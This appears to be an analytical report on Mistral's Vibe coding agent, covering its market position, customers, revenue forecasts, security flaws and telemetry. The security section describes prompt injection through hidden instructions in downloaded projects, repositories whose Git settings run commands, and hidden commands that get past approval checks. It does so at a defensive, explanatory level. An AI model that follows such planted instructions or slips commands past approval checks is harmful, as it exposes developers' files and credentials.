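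A company that insists on running the model itself can also choose weights from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or another developer, train them on its code if the licence permits, and use them in Vibe CLI. Mistral Large 4 has only a narrow lead over such models on recent coding benchmarks. Some defence contractors may rule out Chinese models regardless of their scores, which would leave Mistral with less competition for those customers.

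Mistral argues that most business tasks do not need the most capable model (Nolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). Fixing a rounding error is one such task. Moving a bank's core system to a new programming language may need the most capable model, and Mistral wants companies to hire it for that work too.

### Customers and their results

Mistral has well-known customers, but their public statements contain no measured results for Vibe. In September 2026 Mistral counted more than 125 enterprise customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, up from more than 100 in February. Both counts include customers of any Mistral product, so they don't show how many use the coding agent.

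Several of Mistral's best-known partnerships are for work other than coding. In May, heise online reported that Airbus would use Mistral's AI in product development and perhaps in onboard systems, that BMW was working with Mistral on models for crash simulations, and that ASML was looking at simulations and control systems for chip-making machines. These projects are evidence that large manufacturers trust Mistral with technical work, but not that its coding agent writes good code.

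Seven companies praise the platform in Mistral's post about Studio. The shipping company CMA CGM comes closest to reporting an outcome, saying that each new process it automates is ready for use "in weeks rather than months". It gives releasing cargo, assisting customers and handling transport orders as examples, but doesn't provide a full list of processes or how long each took. Alten, an engineering consultancy, writes mostly about what it will do for clients and says it is still training its developers.

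Mistral chose these customer statements, and some of the customers have a financial interest in its success. BNP Paribas and ASML are investors, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Accenture, Capgemini and Tata Consultancy Services sell projects that use Mistral's products to their clients. The statements are good evidence that companies use Studio but weak evidence of how much they gain from it.

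The one large usage figure for coding comes from Kilo Code, another coding agent and a launch partner for Devstral 2. In Mistral's December post, Kilo Code reported that the model passed 17 billion tokens in its first 24 hours there. This was a "stealth launch", in which developers typically try a model before its maker reveals the name, and Devstral 2 was free at the time. The earlier example session used about 2.05 million tokens, so the total corresponds to

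17,000,000,000 ÷ 2,050,000 ≈ 8,300 sessions

At the later price of $0.90 each, they would have cost about $7,500. Many developers were evidently willing to try a free model, but the figure doesn't show how many kept using it once they had to pay. The figure also comes from the model running in Kilo Code's harness, not in Vibe CLI.

### Independence from American suppliers

Mistral offers some European customers a way to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, a reason to choose it that has little to do with the quality of its code. The EU buys more than 80% of its digital services from foreign providers, most of them American, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. About 60% of Mistral's revenue comes from Europe. In January, France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's AI on national infrastructure, as TIME (2026) reported.

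The risk became more concrete in June, when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model for two weeks. Mythos can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and European companies and governments wanted it for defence. Mensch told Nolan that the episode confirmed what Mistral had been telling its customers. It supports part of his case, because no government can remotely switch off weights that a company already runs on its own servers. But a company that uses Vibe through Mistral's hosted service still depends on a supplier, though that supplier is French rather than American.

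Mistral also needs American technology. It uses Nvidia's processors, and some of its services run on American cloud providers. Vibe's web sessions work with projects on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Mensch says that sovereignty "is not about being isolated" and means having some influence in the supply chain. By that definition, a European bank could gain some independence by running Vibe CLI and a Mistral model on its own Nvidia hardware.

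Nolan also describes a move, which the June cut-off accelerated, towards systems that let companies swap models. Vibe CLI suits this approach because it works with models from developers other than Mistral. A model tuned at great expense on one company's code suits it less well, because the company would lose that investment by switching.

### The €1 billion forecast

Mensch's January forecast is hard to check because later statements used different measures:

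| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Revenue will pass €1 billion by the end of the year |
| February 2026 | Annual run rate is above $400 million; the target is $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by year-end |
| April 2026 | Monthly revenue will reach $80 million by year-end |
| May 2026 | The target is €1 billion ($1.17 billion) in revenue for 2026 |

A run rate is the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, as PYMNTS explains in *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue for the past year. Mistral's revenue was about $200 million in 2025, according to *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire*, daily.dev's summary of a Forbes profile, but its run rate early in 2026 was twice that.

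The April forecast, which Deutscher cites, nearly matches the February target. Monthly revenue of $80 million is a run rate of $960 million. It does not match the May target, which VentureBeat reported in *Mistral AI launches Vibe*. Even if Mistral had earned $80 million in every month of 2026, the total would have been about €820 million at the exchange rate in that article. If monthly revenue instead rose steadily from $33 million in January, the level implied by the February run rate, to $80 million in December, the year's total would be

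12 × (33 + 80) ÷ 2 ≈ $680 million

or about €580 million. Mistral would therefore need to have far exceeded its own April forecast to earn €1 billion within the year. That is possible, since demand may have grown after the cut-off in June and Mistral released a much stronger model in October. However, Mistral gave no revenue figure when it announced its €3 billion funding round in September, so the latest public figures point to a run rate near $1 billion at the end of 2026, and to considerably less than €1 billion in revenue for the year.

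## Security flaws and data collection

Running Vibe in-house keeps a company's code away from outside suppliers, but it doesn't protect the company from code its developers download. Developers often download strangers' projects, for example to try out a library or check a proposed change. A careful developer can read such a project before running any of it, but a coding agent starts working in the folder at once. The agent has the developer's access rights, so it can reach any file or password the developer can.

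A malicious project can include text that steers the model, such as a hidden instruction to send files elsewhere. This is called prompt injection, and permission levels offer some protection against it. But a project can also attack the harness, which loads settings and starts programs such as Git before the model receives anything. If the harness runs the attacker's code at start-up, the user has no tool call to refuse.

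### Project tools and trusted folders

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found a security flaw in Vibe on 12 December 2025, three days after its first release, and notified Mistral the same day. According to Mindgard's *Mistral Vibe CLI Python Tools Code Execution*, a project could include its own Python tools, and Vibe ran them without asking as soon as the user opened the project's folder, even if the user had not turned on automatic approval.

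Mistral added a trusted-folder check in version 1.2.0, which was out by 14 January, so Vibe 2.0 had it from the start. Mistral's mid-2026 README describes how the check works. When a user first starts Vibe in a folder with a `.vibe` subfolder, which holds the project's settings for the agent, Vibe may ask whether the user trusts the folder. It loads the project's skills, hooks and instruction files only if the user trusts the folder, and it remembers the answer for later sessions.

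The check was probably a response to Mindgard's report, since it covers the same subfolder and came within five weeks, but neither company has confirmed this. openSUSE's release log lists the change as a "trusted folder mechanism for local .vibe directories" and doesn't mention a flaw, although it labels another fix, in version 1.1.3, as a security issue. Mistral says in its README that the check is meant to prevent "accidental execution in sensitive directories". Mindgard's page lists no reply or fix.

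Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI kept trusting a folder after its contents had changed. An attacker could add harmful settings to a project that a developer had approved months earlier, and the agent could run them without repeating the trust check. Mindgard doesn't name Vibe there, and Mistral's README doesn't explain whether Vibe asks again when files change. Vibe also treats any folder that users add to a session with `--add-dir` as trusted, including its tools and hooks, so users can skip the check without noticing.

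Mistral has since reduced what a project's files can do. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.24.2* lists custom tools, the feature in Mindgard's report, as deprecated, which usually means a company plans to remove them. A change in *pypi mistral-vibe 2.25.1* makes it harder to inject extra commands into a project's hooks.

### CVE-2026-67623

The most serious published flaw that certainly affects the January product is CVE-2026-67623, its number in a public register of security flaws. A repository's own Git settings could make Vibe run an attacker's command when it checked the project's Git status. The victim only had to use Vibe inside the repository. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-67623 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the command ran with the victim's full privileges. Vibe's trust check did not reliably prevent this because it appeared only in folders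 with a `.vibe` subfolder, and a repository can have Git settings without one.

*CVE-2026-67623* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists a severity of 8.8 out of 10 under version 3 of the CVSS scoring system and 8.6 under version 4. Both scores fall in the "high" range, just below "critical". The two versions use different formulas, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone reassessed the flaw. The scores are high because an attack would be easy and could do a lot of damage, but they don't indicate whether anyone has carried one out.

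OSV's *CVE-2026-67623* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 76 affected versions, from 1.0.0 to 2.23.2, including 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.0.2. The list follows from the range "before 2.23.3", so it doesn't prove that anyone tested each version. But Vibe 2.0 already checked the Git status, so it was almost certainly vulnerable.

Mistral fixed the flaw in version 2.23.3. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-67623* (2026) shows that the CVE number was reserved on 29 July and the entry published on 5 August, when Vibe had been on the market for almost eight months. The fix was available by then, since NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.24.0* (2026) dates the next version to the same day. None of these records shows when Mistral first learned of the flaw, so its response time is unknown.

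In mid-2026, Vibe checked for a new version at most once a day and offered it at the next launch, but users could decline the update and so miss security fixes. Anyone still running the January version for an experiment or a stable setup should therefore open only projects they trust, or run Vibe in a sandbox.

A later flaw, CVE-2026-109429, affected the approval of shell commands. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) reports that a command Vibe classified as harmless could contain a hidden one, which then ran without approval. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and affects versions before 2.25.4. Mistral released the fix on 12 September, about a month before the public advisory. Such a delay gives users time to update before attackers read about the flaw, but users who didn't update had no warning during that month. Attackers could also have studied the fix, because Vibe's code is public.

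### Is Vibe unusual?

Other coding agents have had very similar flaws:

| Agent and flaw | What could happen | Affected versions | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe CLI, CVE-2026-67623 | A repository could run commands | Before 2.23.3 | 8.8 | By 5 August 2026 |
| Vibe CLI, CVE-2026-109429 | A hidden command could avoid approval | Before 2.25.4 | 8.8 | 12 September 2026 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-58764 | An untrusted command could avoid approval | Before 1.0.105 | 9.8 | Version 1.0.105 |
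| Roo Code, CVE-2026-110202 | A forbidden command could avoid approval | All, up to 3.54.0 | 8.8 | None; the project has ended |
| JetBrains Junie CLI, CVE-2026-111091 | A project's settings could run code | Before 26.8.3 | 7.8 | Version 26.8.3 |

Claude Code's higher score doesn't show that its flaw was worse. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-58764* reproduces the factors behind the score, including that the victim doesn't have to do anything. For Vibe's Git flaw, the assessors counted opening the repository as an action by the victim. Under CVSS 3, that difference alone is enough to lower a 9.8 to an 8.8. Claude Code did have an advantage in delivering the fix, because users on its standard settings received it automatically.

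The Git problem was also widespread. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws of this kind in seven coding agents. Four had no fix when the article appeared. Mistral had fixed its own version by August. Mindgard also found security failures in many products besides Vibe. Its talk *Vibe Check* (2026), whose title doesn't refer to Mistral's agent, covers OpenAI Codex, Amazon Kiro, Google Antigravity and Cursor, among others.

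These cases suggest that Vibe has the usual weaknesses of a new kind of software, but they can't show whether it is safer than its rivals. The number of advisories depends on how many people look for flaws and on what a company does with their reports. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a bug that let a repository run commands in Cursor before the user had decided whether to trust it. Cursor fixed the bug within three days, then closed the report as "informative". A company that handles reports this way may have fewer advisories than one that publishes each flaw, even if its product is no safer.

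A clean record can also be wrong. When version 2.9.4 was current, the package-rating site depscope called Mistral's agent "safe to use", gave it full marks for security and listed no known vulnerabilities. That version, one of the 76 in OSV's list, already had the flaw, but nobody had published it yet.

### The supply-chain attack of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, a self-spreading program began a supply-chain attack, publishing malicious versions of packages that other software depends on. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports more than 170 affected packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, its counterpart for Python. They included Mistral's libraries, which developers use to connect their programs to its models.

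Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to one developer's device and found no effect on its global infrastructure. Three of its JavaScript libraries and one Python library had malicious versions:

| | JavaScript libraries | Python library |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | Nine, across three libraries | One, 2.4.6 |
| Time online | From 22:45 UTC on 11 May until about 01:00 on 12 May | About three hours on 12 May |
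| Effect | None, because the malicious part was broken | Searched for passwords and access keys, on Linux only |

GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) gives the start time for the JavaScript libraries. Mistral removed the malicious versions and closed its investigation on 14 May. It advised anyone who had installed one to clean the machine and replace every password and key on it.

No source shows that the attack reached a Vibe CLI installation. Mistral doesn't list Vibe CLI among the affected packages, but Vibe 2.9.4, from the same month, depends on the Python library. Anyone who installed or updated Vibe on Linux during those three hours could therefore have received the malicious version, if Vibe's requirements allowed that version. In 2.10.0, Mistral began pinning Vibe's dependencies, so that an installation gets specific versions of other packages instead of the newest ones. The release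 notes don't link this change to the attack.

Stolen keys were a particular risk for Vibe users at the time, because the agent saved its API key in a plain text file that any program running under the user's account could read. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.17.0* lists a move to the operating system's keyring, which is meant for storing passwords.

The attackers may also have taken some of Mistral's own code. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said core systems and user data were unaffected.

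### What Vibe sends to Mistral

Vibe also sends out some data by design. In October, Brethof AI found that version 3.0.1 had telemetry (automatic reports on how people use a program), crash reports and update checks switched on by default. They are separate from the code that the model needs to do its work:

| Data | Recipient | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage events, once the user has saved a key | Mistral | `enable_telemetry = false` in the settings file |
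| Crash reports | Sentry, a service for tracking software errors | The same line |
| Update checks | PyPI | `enable_update_checks = false` |
| Requests, with code and command output | Whoever hosts the model | Run the model in-house |

Mistral's README doesn't list the usage events and mentions only "usage data", which Mistral may collect to operate, maintain and improve the service. One event, added in version 2.24.0, records how long Vibe takes to start. Neither Mistral nor Brethof AI reports that the events contain source code, and companies can check this in the harness's public code. Crash reports are worth checking too, because error messages often include file names and sometimes fragments of data.

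Telemetry may not have been part of the January product. It doesn't appear in the openSUSE log for any version up to 2.0.2, while NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.7.6* lists a new default address for it, `api.mistral.ai`. Mistral's hosted models use the same address, so a company that relies on them can't block telemetry at its firewall without also blocking the models. It has to use the telemetry setting instead.

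Until August, if a trusted project had its own settings file, Vibe used that file instead of the user's. A developer who had turned telemetry off in their personal settings could therefore have sent usage data when working on a project whose file did not include that setting. Since version 2.24.0, Vibe has combined the two files, so the personal setting applies unless the project changes it. The same version lets administrators enforce settings for a whole company, which should be the most reliable way to keep telemetry off.

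#### Use for training

Turning off telemetry doesn't affect what Mistral may do with the requests. According to Mistral's help page, it can use prompts and replies from users on the Free, Pro and Education plans to improve its models unless they opt out in the privacy settings. The API has a separate opt-out setting. Mistral excludes data from customers on its paid Scale plan from training by default, but users of the free Experiment plan have to opt out themselves. A developer who tries Vibe on private code with a free key could therefore be contributing that code to Mistral's training data. Since Vibe CLI works with either kind of account, the safest course is to opt out in both places.

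#### In-house installations

A firm that chose Vibe to keep its code private gets the most protection by running both the harness and the model on its own machines, without a Mistral key. Brethof AI reports that no usage events reach Mistral in that setup. Crash reports would still go to Sentry unless the firm adds the line that turns them off.

The firm may also want to stop the update checks, but it then has to follow Mistral's releases itself, or it could miss a fix like the one for CVE-2026-67623. Mistral's other self-hosted software needs the same attention. In March, Mistral (2026) disclosed a flaw of severity 7.0 in the self-hosted version of Le Chat. The flaw could give a malicious user access to other files. Mistral supplied the patch, but each customer had to install it.
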